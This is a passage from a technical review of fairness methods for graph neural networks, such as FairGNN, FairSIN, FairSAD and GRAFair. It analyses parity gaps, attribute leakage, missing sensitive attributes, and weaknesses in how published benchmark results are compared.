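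Sasaki finds a clearer trade-off on the new graphs than on the older ones. Across the combinations tested, the correlation between AUC and the parity gap was 0.87 on Wikidata and 0.05 on Bail. Part of this pattern may come from models that learned very little. On Wikidata, a model that always gives the more common answer is right for 66.8% of people. With a GCN, FairGNN had an accuracy of 66.5% and a gap of 0.2 points, while FairSIN, which tries to neutralise the attribute's influence, had 73.0% and 21.1 points. FairGNN's small gap is what one would expect if it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

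Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared 28 models, some of which don't use links, on five datasets. They combined accuracy and the parity gap into one score, the distance from perfect accuracy and a gap of zero, so lower is better. The best average score was 30.5 ± 4.2, from a model that doesn't use links and gives some combinations of group and label more weight in training. The best of their own graph methods scored 30.7 ± 4.6 and FairGNN scored 32.8 ± 2.6. The spreads are too wide to name a winner, but the comparison gives no evidence that these datasets require a fair GNN.

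Data is still scarce in recent work. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tests fairness between demographic groups on a single dataset. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) criticizes evaluations in graph learning generally for relying on a small number of real networks.

### Same name, different results

Results for one method on one dataset can differ greatly between papers. These are the published AUCs and parity gaps on German:

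| Study | NIFTY | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|
| NIFTY's original paper | 0.703 / 15.1 ± 8.2 | 0.752 / 38.1 ± 4.9 |
| Qian and colleagues | 0.693 / 4.8 ± 1.7 | 0.625 / 1.8 ± 3.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.629 / 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.529 / 14.2 ± 0.8 |

NIFTY has the smaller gap in two of the studies and FairGNN in the third. One cause of this disagreement is the rule for choosing the final model. Qian and colleagues applied three existing rules to NIFTY on German and got parity gaps of 2.6, 8.2 and 5.6 points, with accuracies of 69.2%, 69.2% and 61.6%. They also found that NIFTY's original paper used different rules for NIFTY and FairGNN. On a small network of basketball players, the rule used for FairGNN selected a model that predicted "no" for everyone, with a parity gap of zero and an accuracy of 47.9%.

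Papers can also use different versions of the same dataset. Credit has 200,526 links in Dong and colleagues' benchmark and 1,421,858 in Qian and colleagues' study, a difference too large to come from counting each link twice. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' version of German uses age instead of gender as the sensitive attribute and links each person to the ten most similar others.

### How tuning can reverse a ranking

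Suppose two invented methods, A and B, reach these accuracies at three parity gaps:

| Parity gap | A | B, tuned | B, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| 4 points | 77% | 76% | 71% |
| 2 points | 70% | 74% | 69% |

A paper that reports each tuned method's most accurate point would rank A first, with 80% accuracy against 78% at the same gap. A paper that reports the smallest gap with an accuracy of at least 70% would rank B first, with 74% against 70%. If A's developers tune their own method but run B with its default settings, A looks better at every gap. Reporting the whole trade-off curve would show how the ranking depends on the chosen point, but it would not correct for unequal tuning.

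Tuning has large effects. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) found that a search of 500 training rounds was too short for one method on Pokec, and that longer training improved both accuracy and fairness. According to *FMP* (2022), accuracy and the parity gap on Pokec are extremely sensitive to the setting that controls how strongly the model smooths over links. For the method in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, the parity gap on German ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 points depending on the settings, while accuracy stayed near 70%, the same accuracy as predicting that everyone is a good risk.

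Weak baselines are common in graph learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 papers, few of which are likely to concern fairness. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% reported a significantly worse score for at least one competing method than another paper had already published for it.

A large relative improvement over a weak baseline can look like progress. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports a parity gap on German that is 98.8% smaller than a GCN's, but it doesn't compare against an MLP. The GCN's gap is large mainly because of the added links, and predicting the same label for every node would reduce it by 100%.

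### Parity gaps without probes

In their comparisons, Qian, Dong, Sasaki, Pérez-Peralta and their colleagues score the predictions for one task. They don't train a probe on the embeddings, so they don't measure leakage.

Fairwalk's results on Pokec show that a method can narrow the parity gap without reducing leakage. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, Fairwalk reduced the parity gap between regions on Pokec-z from 5.5 points to 0.6. But in Wang and colleagues' test on a Pokec sample of the same size, a linear probe identified users' regions as well from Fairwalk's embeddings as from untreated ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different versions of the random-walk program. Still, a developer who chose Fairwalk for its small parity gap could share embeddings that reveal most users' regions.

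## Removing an attribute that is known for few people

Most of the methods described so far need the sensitive attribute of every person in the training data. A discriminator needs the true attribute values to learn from, MONET needs each group's average, and DeBayes needs to count each node's links to every group. But many people keep this information private. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) cites a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public.

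The law can also restrict collection. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to treat applicants fairly without asking about their race, religion, nationality or sex. EU law may allow developers to process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Even so, the data are scarce (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2025, *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*).

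### FairGNN

Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, fills in the missing attributes before trying to hide them. A separate GNN, the estimator, learns from the few people whose attribute the developer knows and predicts everyone else's. Homophily makes this possible. In Pokec-z, for example, nearly all links join users from the same region, so knowing the region of a few users reveals a lot about where the others are from.

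A second GNN computes each person's embedding h and predicts the task label ŷ from it. An adversary reads h and tries to predict ŝ, which is the true attribute where the developer knows it and the estimate elsewhere. Training minimises

L_label + L_estimator + α × |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| + β × L_adversary,

where L_adversary is the average log probability that the adversary gives to ŝ. The adversary's own training raises this last term. (The printed formula subtracts it, which would train the GNN to help the adversary.)

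Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty because adversarial training is unstable. If the estimated attribute ŝ is 0 or 1 and a share r of people have ŝ = 1, its covariance with the prediction equals r(1 − r) times the difference between the estimated groups' average predictions. With groups of equal size, a difference of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.05. The penalty therefore narrows the parity gap directly, but it does not hide the attribute when the embedding is used for other tasks.

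### How wrong estimates weaken the removal

If the adversarial training reaches its optimum, h has the same distribution in both estimated groups. Dai and Wang prove that h then also has the same distribution in both true groups, provided that the estimates carry some information about the true attribute and that, among people of the same true group, the estimator's errors are unrelated to h.

Let a be the share of people with ŝ = 1 who really belong to group 1, and b the share of people with ŝ = 0 who do. Each estimated group is a mixture of the two true groups, so for any region B of the embedding space,

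P(h in B | ŝ = 1) − P(h in B | ŝ = 0) = (a − b) × [P(h in B | s = 1) − P(h in B | s = 0)].

If the left side is zero and a differs from b, the expression in brackets must be zero too. An estimator that is often wrong is therefore good enough in theory.

Real training stops short of the optimum, and then the errors matter. By the same equation, the attacker's advantage on the true attribute is the advantage on the estimated one divided by |a − b|. Suppose training reduces the advantage on the estimated attribute to 0.06:

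| Size of group 1 | Estimator right in each group | a − b | Advantage on the true attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The last row is worse than the first because most of the people the estimator assigns to a small minority don't belong to it.

The assumption about errors is also doubtful. Dai and Wang consider it generally true because the estimator and the classifier share no weights, but both use the same links and features. Suppose a school has 100 women and 100 men, and the estimator is right about 80 of each. Forty women and no men play netball, but the estimator was trained on too few known cases to learn this, and all 20 women it mistakes for men are players. If the embedding records only who plays netball, each estimated group has 20 players among its 100 members, so the adversary finds no difference between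 the groups. But an attacker who guesses that every player is a woman has an advantage of 0.4.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* that if the fairness penalty can change the estimates of the sensitive attribute, a model could shrink the measured gap by moving people between the estimated groups. For example, a model that predicts yes for 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men could relabel 15 of the men predicted yes as women and 15 of the women predicted no as men. Both estimated groups would then have 45 yes predictions, but the true gap would still be 0.3. FairGNN's printed objective allows this because it trains the estimator on the whole loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues prevent it by training the estimator first and blocking the fairness loss from changing its estimates.

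### Results with few known attributes

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on the two Pokec networks and on a network of NBA basketball players, where the sensitive attribute is nationality (US or overseas). The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the parity gap in points.

| Network | Known attributes in training | GCN | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 200 of 67,797 | 70.2 / 9.9 | 70.0 / 0.9 |
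| Pokec-n | 200 of 66,569 | 70.5 / 9.6 | 70.1 / 0.8 |
| NBA | 50 of 403 | 71.2 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 1.0 |

By these figures, FairGNN removed about 90% of the parity gap with almost no loss of accuracy. In Qian and colleagues' later test on Pokec, however, it lost most of the accuracy gained from using the links.

Dai and Wang then varied the number of Pokec-z users whose attribute was known from 200 (0.3%) to 3,000 (4.4%). With the estimator, the parity gap stayed low, and accuracy rose slightly as more attributes were known. Without the estimator, the gap was large at 200 and narrowed as the number grew, while accuracy fell slightly. This is probably because the estimator lets the adversary train on everyone from the start, so extra known attributes only make the estimates more accurate. Without it, each known attribute adds another person to whom the fairness constraint applies.

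The estimator didn't have to be very good. Its AUC for region was 0.80, and replacing it with a network that ignores links lowered the AUC to 0.69 but widened the parity gap only slightly. This fits the theorem, but only for parity. Dai and Wang used a linear adversary and didn't train a probe on the finished embeddings, so a non-linear probe might still recover the region.

Other methods can be more sensitive to missing attributes. In *FairGE*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed some of the attributes in the Credit dataset and retested three fair models. For one of them, FMP, the parity gap roughly doubled when a tenth of the attributes were missing, but it did not grow steadily as more were removed.

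In Dai and Wang's experiments, the people with known attributes were a random sample, but real disclosure is unlikely to be random. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the example of software engineering, where men may state their gender more readily than women. An estimator trained on the few women who state theirs may recognise only women like them, and the adversary would then treat many other women as men.

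### FairGLite

*Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGLite, which also estimates the missing attributes but gives confident estimates more weight. FairGLite trains an estimator, freezes it, and then learns a mask that scales the entries of each person's embedding. The training loss uses the maximum mean discrepancy between the estimated groups, which is zero when their distributions match. To compute it, FairGLite adds the average similarity of pairs within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs across groups. Someone classified with a confidence of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as someone in the same group classified with a confidence of 0.6.

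Wang, Yin and colleagues argue that a constraint based on an uncertain estimate may do harm, and that people who are hard to classify are less likely to face discrimination. But the estimator may be uncertain only because it had few examples, and an attacker with more examples could classify the same people easily.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the parity gap. The bound includes the average distance of people's embeddings from their own group's mean, so it can be large even when the two groups have identical distributions and the gap is zero. The bound also applies to the true groups, whereas training can match only the estimated ones.

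### fairGNN-WOD

fairGNN-WOD uses no known attributes in training. It relies on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns hidden variables from which it can reconstruct the data. One of these variables stands for the missing attribute, on the assumption that the attribute influences people's links and features. But nothing tells the network which attribute to find. If friendships in a school follow both gender and year group, the hidden variable may represent year group, and the method would then hide the wrong attribute.

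A penalty also pushes the hidden variables towards independence from the task label so that, for example, the system doesn't infer someone's race from a loan decision. When base rates differ between groups, this makes the inferred attribute less accurate. In the chess club example, where 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men join, any guess about gender that is unrelated to joining must be wrong for at least 27 of the 200 students. The loss of accuracy is smaller on Pokec and Credit, where base rates differ little.

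The second stage splits each embedding into several parts, finds the part that best predicts the inferred attribute, and masks it. It also penalises the covariance between the inferred attribute and the predictions. Another penalty is meant to make the parts independent, but it only makes their distributions different, so two parts could satisfy it even if one always equalled the other plus ten.

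### Grad2Fair

*Grad2Fair* (2026) trains two models without inferring the attribute. It finds the people whom the first model misclassifies and calculates how strongly that model's loss responds to small changes in each person's features. It rescales the result to a number k between 0 and 1. The second model trains with a weight of 1 + λk on each misclassified person and 1 on everyone else. With λ = 10 and k = 0.5, a misclassified person counts six times as much as a correctly classified one.

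The idea is that a biased model makes its most serious errors on the disadvantaged group, so correcting those errors helps that group even if nobody knows who belongs to it. An optional step exaggerates the first model's bias by training it only on people for whom it already makes confident predictions. The paper omits this step in its results for Credit and Pokec-n because the parity gap was usually smaller without it.

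Giving misclassified people extra weight may equalise predictions, but it does not train the model to remove the attribute from the embedding. Improving accuracy might even require encoding the attribute.

### Comparing the results

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the parity gap in points, first for an untreated GCN and then for each method.

| Method | Known attributes in training | Credit | Pokec-n |
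|---|---|---|---|
| FairGLite | 60% | 78.1 / 11.7 → 74.3 / 3.5 | 68.9 / 8.4 → 68.9 / 2.3 |
| fairGNN-WOD | none | 78.1 / 11.7 → 75.4 / 3.6 | 68.9 / 8.4 → 69.1 / 2.8 |
| Grad2Fair | none | 73.8 / 11.9 → 75.0 / 4.7 | 68.6 / 2.8 → 67.2 / 0.9 |

(The fairGNN-WOD paper labels its Pokec scores as AUC, but the FairGLite paper reports the same GCN scores as accuracy.)

All three methods narrowed the gap, but on Credit they were all less accurate than always predicting the more common label, which is 77.9% accurate. Grad2Fair's gap on Credit varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. On Pokec-n, the untreated GCN's gap was 8.4 points in two of the papers and 2.8 in the third, so the final gaps don't show which method is best.

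fairGNN-WOD did about as well without any known attributes as FairGLite did with 60% of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues credit an inferred attribute that closely follows the true one. Another possibility is that narrowing the parity gap on these datasets doesn't require much knowledge of the attribute. A direct comparison of the inferred and true attributes would help to decide between these explanations.

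In the FairGLite paper's test on Credit, FairGNN had a parity gap of 12.3 points, wider than the untreated GCN's, and an accuracy of only 68.7%. Missing attributes are probably not the main reason for this poor result, since FairGNN was given the attribute for far more people here than in Dai and Wang's own tests. Differences in tuning may explain more, since FairGNN did narrow the gap in Qian and colleagues' experiments on Credit.

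None of the three papers measured leakage with a probe, so the embeddings might still reveal people's age or region.

### Inferring an attribute in order to hide it

FairGNN's estimator infers sensitive attributes that people chose not to disclose, and Luo and colleagues object to such methods for this reason. *FairGU* (2026), a method for making a trained GNN forget selected data, still begins by estimating the sensitive attribute of every user whose attribute is missing.

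Some inference of the attribute is hard to avoid if the embedding must be independent of it. If nobody could infer the attribute from the graph, no embedding computed from the graph alone would reveal it, and there would be nothing to remove. When the data reveal more about the attribute, the developer has more to remove but can also estimate the attribute more accurately. The developer can limit the harm by deleting the estimator and its estimates after training, since the embedding can be used without them. People who withheld the attribute may still object that the developer inferred it at all.

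FairGE replaces each missing value of the sensitive attribute with zero instead of inferring it, but zero is also the code for one of the two groups. Its theory measures fairness by how closely the embedding resembles the original attribute. An embedding that copied the attribute would score perfectly on that measure, so the theory gives no evidence that FairGE hides the attribute.

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues instead apply their parity penalties only to people whose attribute the developer knows. This avoids inferring the attribute for anyone else, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of the gap between groups. With 100 known people in each group and yes predictions for about half of them, the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points. A model could therefore have a low penalty on those 200 people and still treat the groups differently among everyone else.

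### Checking the result without true attributes

The same shortage of data makes it hard to test whether an embedding still reveals the attribute. In the published experiments, the researchers knew the attribute of everyone in the test set, even when they hid it in training. A company that knows the attribute of only 200 people would have to divide them between training a probe and testing it. Even if it could test the probe on all 200, with 100 in each attribute group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 would be about 0.04.

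Testing against estimated attributes gives more data but can be misleading. If the estimator's errors are unrelated to the predictions within each true group, the measured parity gap is the true gap multiplied by |a − b|. With a − b = 0.6, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 3. The developer could correct for this, but would need some true attributes to find a and b. In the netball example, no correction would work because the measured difference is zero.

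*Grad2Fair* proposes a measure of bias that needs no attributes, called GradDist. It plots the distribution of the misclassified people's gradients, finds the two highest peaks, and divides the distance between them by the full range of the gradients. On three families of artificial graphs, GradDist correlated with the amount of bias built into them at between 0.87 and 0.90. But two peaks could reflect any division among people, not only the one the developer cares about. A real bias may also not show up in the gradients. On Pokec-z, the gradients of misclassified users from the two regions overlapped completely, although the untreated GCN had a parity gap of 8.2 points.

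## Methods meant to keep useful information while reducing bias

Removing everything correlated with a sensitive attribute also removes information that later tasks need. Suppose 40 of a school's 100 women and none of its 100 men play netball, and netball training clashes with the chess club. Deleting the netball feature makes gender harder to recover, but it also removes the information about which women are busy on chess evenings. Several recent methods try to reduce bias without this loss, and some papers report that accuracy rises as the parity gap shrinks.

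A method that deletes friendships between women to reduce homophily also loses information about those friends' hobbies, which could help predict whether someone is interested in chess. A more careful method could keep that information. But independence itself requires some loss, because an embedding that is independent of gender can't record that someone plays netball if that would identify her as a woman.

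### FairSIN

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *FairSIN* (2024), object mainly to the avoidable loss of information. Their method takes the average features of each person's neighbours in the other group, multiplies them by a strength δ, and adds the result to that person's features x, without deleting anything.

For example, suppose Carla does 2 hours of sport a week, Finn does 6, and each is the other's only friend of the opposite sex. With δ = 1, Carla's number becomes 2 + 6 and Finn's 6 + 2, so they are identical. With δ = 0.5, the numbers are 5 and 7, which are closer together but can still be told apart. With δ = 2, they are 14 and 10, so the difference is as large as before but reversed. Yang and colleagues show that, for a linear predictor, the average difference between the scores for the right and the wrong group is multiplied by 1 − δ. As with MONET, this result concerns averages, and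 a non-linear probe might still recover the attribute.

Many people have no neighbour in the other group. Users in Pokec-n have 16.5 neighbours on average, of whom only 0.73 come from the other region. FairSIN therefore trains a small neural network to predict the average features of a person's other-group neighbours from the person's own features. It trains the network on people who have such neighbours, then uses its predictions for everyone.

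The trained network computes the added features from x alone, so they can't contain anything about the person that x lacks. Yang and colleagues describe these features as a source of extra information, but at best they make information already in x easier for the GNN to use. If the calculation can be reversed, it also removes no information about the sensitive attribute.

The full FairSIN method repeats the addition at every GNN layer and combines this with adversarial training against a discriminator. The GNN minimises L_T − L_D, the added networks minimise L_F − L_D, and the discriminator minimises L_D, where L_T is the task loss, L_F is the error in predicting neighbours' features, and L_D is the discriminator's loss.

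The table gives accuracy in per cent and the parity gap in points for a GCN, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.6 ± 0.5 / 3.8 ± 0.9 | 66.8 ± 1.1 / 4.0 ± 1.0 |
| Features added once, before training | 68.0 ± 1.5 / 1.2 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 1.4 / 2.5 ± 1.0 |
| Discriminator only | 68.4 ± 0.6 / 2.5 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 1.3 / 2.0 ± 1.0 |
| Full FairSIN | 69.3 ± 0.3 / 0.6 ± 0.2 | 67.8 ± 0.7 / 1.5 ± 0.7 |

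With two other GNN designs, the full method also had higher accuracy and a smaller gap on both networks. The accuracy gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Adding the features before training did not raise the GCN's accuracy, so the extra features alone don't explain the gain. The method still involves a trade-off, since raising δ from 0 to 10 on Pokec-n kept narrowing the parity gap but lowered accuracy.

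A simpler variant only gives more weight to links between groups. This can increase bias, as it did with GraphSAGE on the Bail dataset, where it widened the gap from 1.1 points to 4.0.

The untreated GCN was probably not well tuned. Yang and colleagues searched 27 combinations of settings for the added network, as well as different values of δ, but took the GNN's settings from an earlier paper. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, an untreated GCN had an accuracy of 70.2% on Pokec-n and 69.4% on Pokec-z, higher than full FairSIN's on both. The two studies may have split the data differently, but FairSIN's gain could come from compensating for a poorly tuned GCN.

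The evidence that FairSIN hides the sensitive attribute is weaker than the evidence that it equalises predictions. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict the attribute from the input features and found less leakage after FairSIN's addition to those features, though a round of message passing restored some of the leakage. They did not test the final embeddings for leakage.

### FairSAD

*Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* argues against discarding information that is related to both the task and the sensitive attribute. Its method, FairSAD, is designed to collect all information about the attribute in one part of the embedding and then weaken that part.

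For each link, a small network reads the two people's features and divides the link's weight among four channels. A friendship between two netball players might count 0.7 in one channel and 0.1 in each of the others. Each channel has its own GNN, which produces 4 of the embedding's 16 numbers. A learned mask then multiplies each of the 16 numbers by a value that is usually close to 0 or 1. Training minimises

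L_task + α × (L_distance + L_channel) + β × Σ |Cov(s, cᵢ)|,

where cᵢ is the i-th number after masking and s is the attribute. L_distance adds up the distance correlations between pairs of channels. L_channel is the loss of a classifier that guesses which channel a set of numbers came from. Minimising it makes the channels look different from one another, which isn't the same as making them independent.

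The theory rests on the false lemma that if the channels are fully independent of each other, at most one can be related to the attribute. Suppose each student tosses two fair coins. All students with two heads are women, all with two tails are men, and those with one of each are equally likely to be women or men. The coins are independent, but either one alone predicts gender correctly 75% of the time.

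Even if the attribute were confined to one channel, using the mask to switch that channel off would delete the information that the method is meant to preserve. Shrinking the channel's values instead would lower the covariance, but a later program could scale them back up and recover the attribute.

The experiments compare FairSAD with a one-layer GCN:

| Dataset | AUC | F1 (%) | Parity gap (points) |
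|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.659 → 0.704 | 77.3 → 82.3 | 36.3 → 0.3 |
| Bail | 0.871 → 0.885 | 79.0 → 78.2 | 9.2 → 3.0 |
| Credit | 0.707 → 0.721 | 84.2 → 87.4 | 10.2 → 2.5 |
| Pokec-z | 0.764 → 0.763 | 70.3 → 69.0 | 3.9 → 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | 0.739 → 0.737 | 65.6 → 63.3 | 2.8 → 1.9 |

The researchers tuned every method on validation data, which makes this a fairer comparison than FairSIN's. The gain in utility disappears on the two Pokec networks, where AUC is unchanged within the margin of error and F1 falls by one to two points. The parity gap on Pokec-z still narrows clearly, with little loss of utility.

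The higher F1 scores on German and Credit are less impressive than they look, because predicting the more common label for everyone gives an F1 of 82.4% on German, where about 70% of people are good risks, and 87.6% on Credit. FairSAD probably gave nearly everyone in German the same prediction, which would also explain the tiny parity gap. Its AUC of 0.704 shows that its scores still rank good risks above bad ones better than chance, so a different threshold could widen the gap.

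Removing parts of the method had mixed effects. Without the mask, the gap on Pokec-z was 4.2 points, no better than the GCN's. Without the separate channels, the gap on Pokec-n was 5.8 points, twice the GCN's, but the gap on Credit hardly changed. The study did not test whether the sensitive attribute could be predicted from the embeddings, so its results show more equal predictions but do not establish that the embeddings are independent of that attribute.

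### GRAFair

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, replace the discriminator with a limit on how much information the embedding can carry. Let G be the graph with its features, S the attribute, Y the task label and Z the embedding. Their method, GRAFair, has the same aim as Lin and colleagues' later one, which is to minimise leakage plus information irrelevant to the task, minus a multiple of the useful part:

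I(S; Z) + I(G; Z | S, Y) − α × I(Y; Z | S).

GRAFair computes Z from G and random noise, so anyone who knows G learns nothing more about Z from S or Y. The information in Z therefore splits into the same three parts as in Lin and colleagues' method, and with β = α + 1 the objective again reduces to

I(G; Z) − β × I(Y; Z | S).

Nobody can calculate these two quantities exactly for a real network, so GRAFair uses computable bounds. For every number in a person's embedding, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the number as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. This form lets training adjust μ and σ with ordinary gradients. The information I(G; Z) is at most the average KL divergence between each person's distribution and a fixed reference distribution, here the standard normal. For one number, this divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only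 if μ = 0 and σ = 1, when z is just the noise ε.

For the second quantity, GRAFair trains a decoder to predict Y from Z and S. Since I(Y; Z | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | Z, S), and a decoder's cross-entropy is never below H(Y | Z, S), the information is at least H(Y | S) minus the cross-entropy. H(Y | S) is fixed by the data. The final loss is therefore

average KL divergence + β × decoder's cross-entropy.

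The bound on I(G; Z) also limits leakage, because I(S; Z) can't exceed I(G; Z). This is an advantage over a discriminator only if the KL divergence is small. If women's embedding values centre on 1 and men's on −1, each with a spread of 1, the divergence is only 0.5, yet an attacker's advantage is 0.68. Zhang and colleagues found the best balance on Bail at β = 1,000. At that weight, lowering the cross-entropy by one unit offsets up to 1,000 units of added divergence, so the limit on leakage may be too loose to be useful. They also warn that a low β may let the attribute leak, although in theory it compresses the embedding more and should reduce leakage.

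### Useful to whom?

GRAFair's decoder knows the attribute, but later users get only the embedding. To see the difference, take the original chess club, which 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men will join, and an embedding with three possible values:

| Embedding | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, all will join | 30, all will join |
| B | 30, none will join | 30, all will join |
| C | 40, none will join | 40, none will join |

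The embedding is independent of gender because each value is equally common among women and men. A decoder that knows gender predicts every student correctly, so I(Y; Z | S) is as high as it can be. A user who doesn't know gender must make the same prediction for all 60 students with value B, and so is wrong about either 30 women or 30 men. The two groups' error rates sum to 0.3, which equals the lower bound. Later users who don't know gender can therefore still face the trade-off even when the training objective reaches its ideal value.

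### GRAFair's results

Zhang and colleagues tested GRAFair on German, Credit and Bail with four GNN designs. With a GCN, the parity gap fell from 43.2 points to 0.8 on German, from 7.5 to 1.2 on Credit and from 8.5 to 1.2 on Bail. F1 rose on all three datasets.

On Credit, the F1 of 87.8% is almost the same as that of always predicting the more common label. With GraphSAGE, it was 87.6%, and not a single prediction changed when the researchers added noise to people's features or flipped their sensitive attribute. A model that ignores its input would behave in the same way. On German, the F1 was 80.95% in all five runs, exactly what calling everyone a good risk would give if 68% of the test set were good risks. (That rule would have a parity gap of zero, though, and not the reported 0.8 points.)

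The results on Bail conflict with the lower bound. With GraphSAGE, GRAFair had an F1 of 99.3% and a parity gap of 1.5 points. The base-rate gap in Bail is 7.5 points, so the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 6.0 points. The groups are almost equal in size, so at least 3% of all predictions must be wrong. But about 38% of defendants have a positive label, so an F1 of 99.3% means that only about 0.5% of predictions were wrong. Both scores can be right only if the base-rate gap in the test set was about 2.5 points or less, which is unlikely in a random sample of a few thousand defendants. The reported scores for a fourth design, ChebNet, have the same problem.

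Giving the decoder the sensitive attribute appears to matter. Without it, the GCN version's parity gap on Bail was 13.1 points instead of 1.2. Replacing the random encoder with an ordinary one gave a gap of 5.8 points. The study did not probe the embeddings for the attribute.

### Several embeddings instead of one

In *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*, Lee, Shin and Kim (2024) argue that a single embedding mixes bias from people's features with bias from their links, and that each needs its own treatment. Their method, DAB-GNN, learns one embedding from a graph that links people with similar features, another from the real links with random starting features, and a third for bias that arises when features and links interact. It matches the groups' distributions within each embedding and then joins the three. Matching each embedding separately doesn't make the joined one independent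 of the sensitive attribute, since the three could still reveal it in combination.

*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) combines this idea with GRAFair's objective. Its method, FairMIB, uses a view with only the features, a view with only the links, and a diffusion view that spreads features over several steps. Each view has its own random encoder and KL penalty. Another loss pulls the three embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. As in GRAFair, the decoder receives the true sensitive attribute during training.

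Before spreading the features, FairMIB divides each person's features by the estimated probability of that person's group given those features. This is meant to balance the groups, but it can reveal the sensitive attribute. Suppose a woman and a man have identical features, and 80% of people with those features are women. The method divides her features by 0.8 and his by 0.2, so his become four times as large as hers and the two can be told apart. Inverse-probability weights like these are normally used to count people more or less heavily in an average, where they don't reveal the attribute.

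The paper's comparison gives these accuracies and parity gaps:

| Model | Bail | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.6 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 12.5 | 68.5 / 4.2 | 66.2 / 2.8 |
| GRAFair | 84.0 / 1.3 | 77.3 / 1.1 | 62.3 / 1.4 | 66.2 / 3.2 |
| DAB-GNN | 89.7 / 0.9 | 78.3 / 0.7 | 67.3 / 1.6 | 67.2 / 1.6 |
| FairMIB | 85.6 / 1.2 | 78.6 / 0.4 | 66.2 / 0.7 | 66.4 / 1.1 |

FairMIB had the smallest gap on three of these datasets, but on Pokec-z it was 2.4 points less accurate than the GCN. DAB-GNN was better on both measures on Bail and more accurate on both Pokec networks. GRAFair lost six points of accuracy on Pokec-z and did not narrow the gap on Pokec-n. Its F1 on Bail was 80.0%, while Zhang and colleagues reported 92.1% with a GCN.

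Some of the scores listed for competing methods are doubtful. For FairGNN on Pokec-n, the table matches the FairSAD paper on F1, parity gap and spreads, but lists an AUC exactly two points lower, at 71.49 ± 0.28 instead of 73.49 ± 0.28. The accuracy is also exactly two points below the one Yang and colleagues published, again with an identical spread. Separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely, so the table probably reuses published results and contains errors. With the published scores, FairGNN would beat FairMIB on both AUC and accuracy, although its parity gap would still be twice as large.

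### How both measures can improve

A method can improve both accuracy and parity if the starting model is not on the best attainable trade-off curve. The table shows three invented models for the chess club, with the number of students correctly predicted to join in brackets.

| Model | Women predicted to join | Men predicted to join | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained | 20 (15) | 70 (50) | 75% | 50 points |
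| Well trained | 30 (24) | 60 (50) | 84% | 30 points |
| Well trained, with parity | 45 (27) | 45 (41) | 78% | 0 |

A paper that compares the third model with the first would report a three-point gain in accuracy and no parity gap. But the third model is six points less accurate than the second. Both comparisons are correct, but only the comparison with the second model measures how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity.

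The poorly trained model also makes the difference between the groups larger than it is. Its parity gap is 50 points, while a perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 30. Correcting this excess can make predictions both fairer and more accurate. The GCNs on German are an extreme case, with parity gaps of 34 to 43 points in these papers and a base-rate gap of 7.5.

A fairness method can improve a weak model for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Penalties and added noise can reduce overfitting, and a larger network or more tuning can also help. To separate these effects, researchers could compare the method with a baseline that has the same architecture and the same amount of tuning but no fairness terms.

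The lower bound leaves plenty of room for such gains on Pokec. Full FairSIN misclassifies roughly 31% of users in Pokec-n, so the two regions' error rates sum to around 60 points, while the base-rate gap is only a few points. On Wikidata the gap is 56 points, since Sasaki's counts show that 77% of the men and 21% of the women in the labelled data are politicians. Any model that achieved exact parity there would misclassify at least 10% of all people, which fits the clear trade-off that Sasaki found on that network.

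Results from 2026 give little reason to think that newer methods avoid the trade-off. In the comparison by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, one of their new graph methods had an average accuracy of 66.9% and a parity gap of 5.1 ± 8.8 points, while FairGNN, published five years earlier, had 68.0% and 5.2 ± 5.3. The strongest recent result is Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp, which they tested on three kinds of task against 18 other methods. They claim a much smaller parity gap with a negligible loss of utility, but they don't claim that utility improves too.

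## FairProp and the equalising of group averages

Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp makes the groups' average vectors equal after every round of message passing. It uses nearly the same projection as MONET but builds it into a GNN, and it does not train a discriminator.

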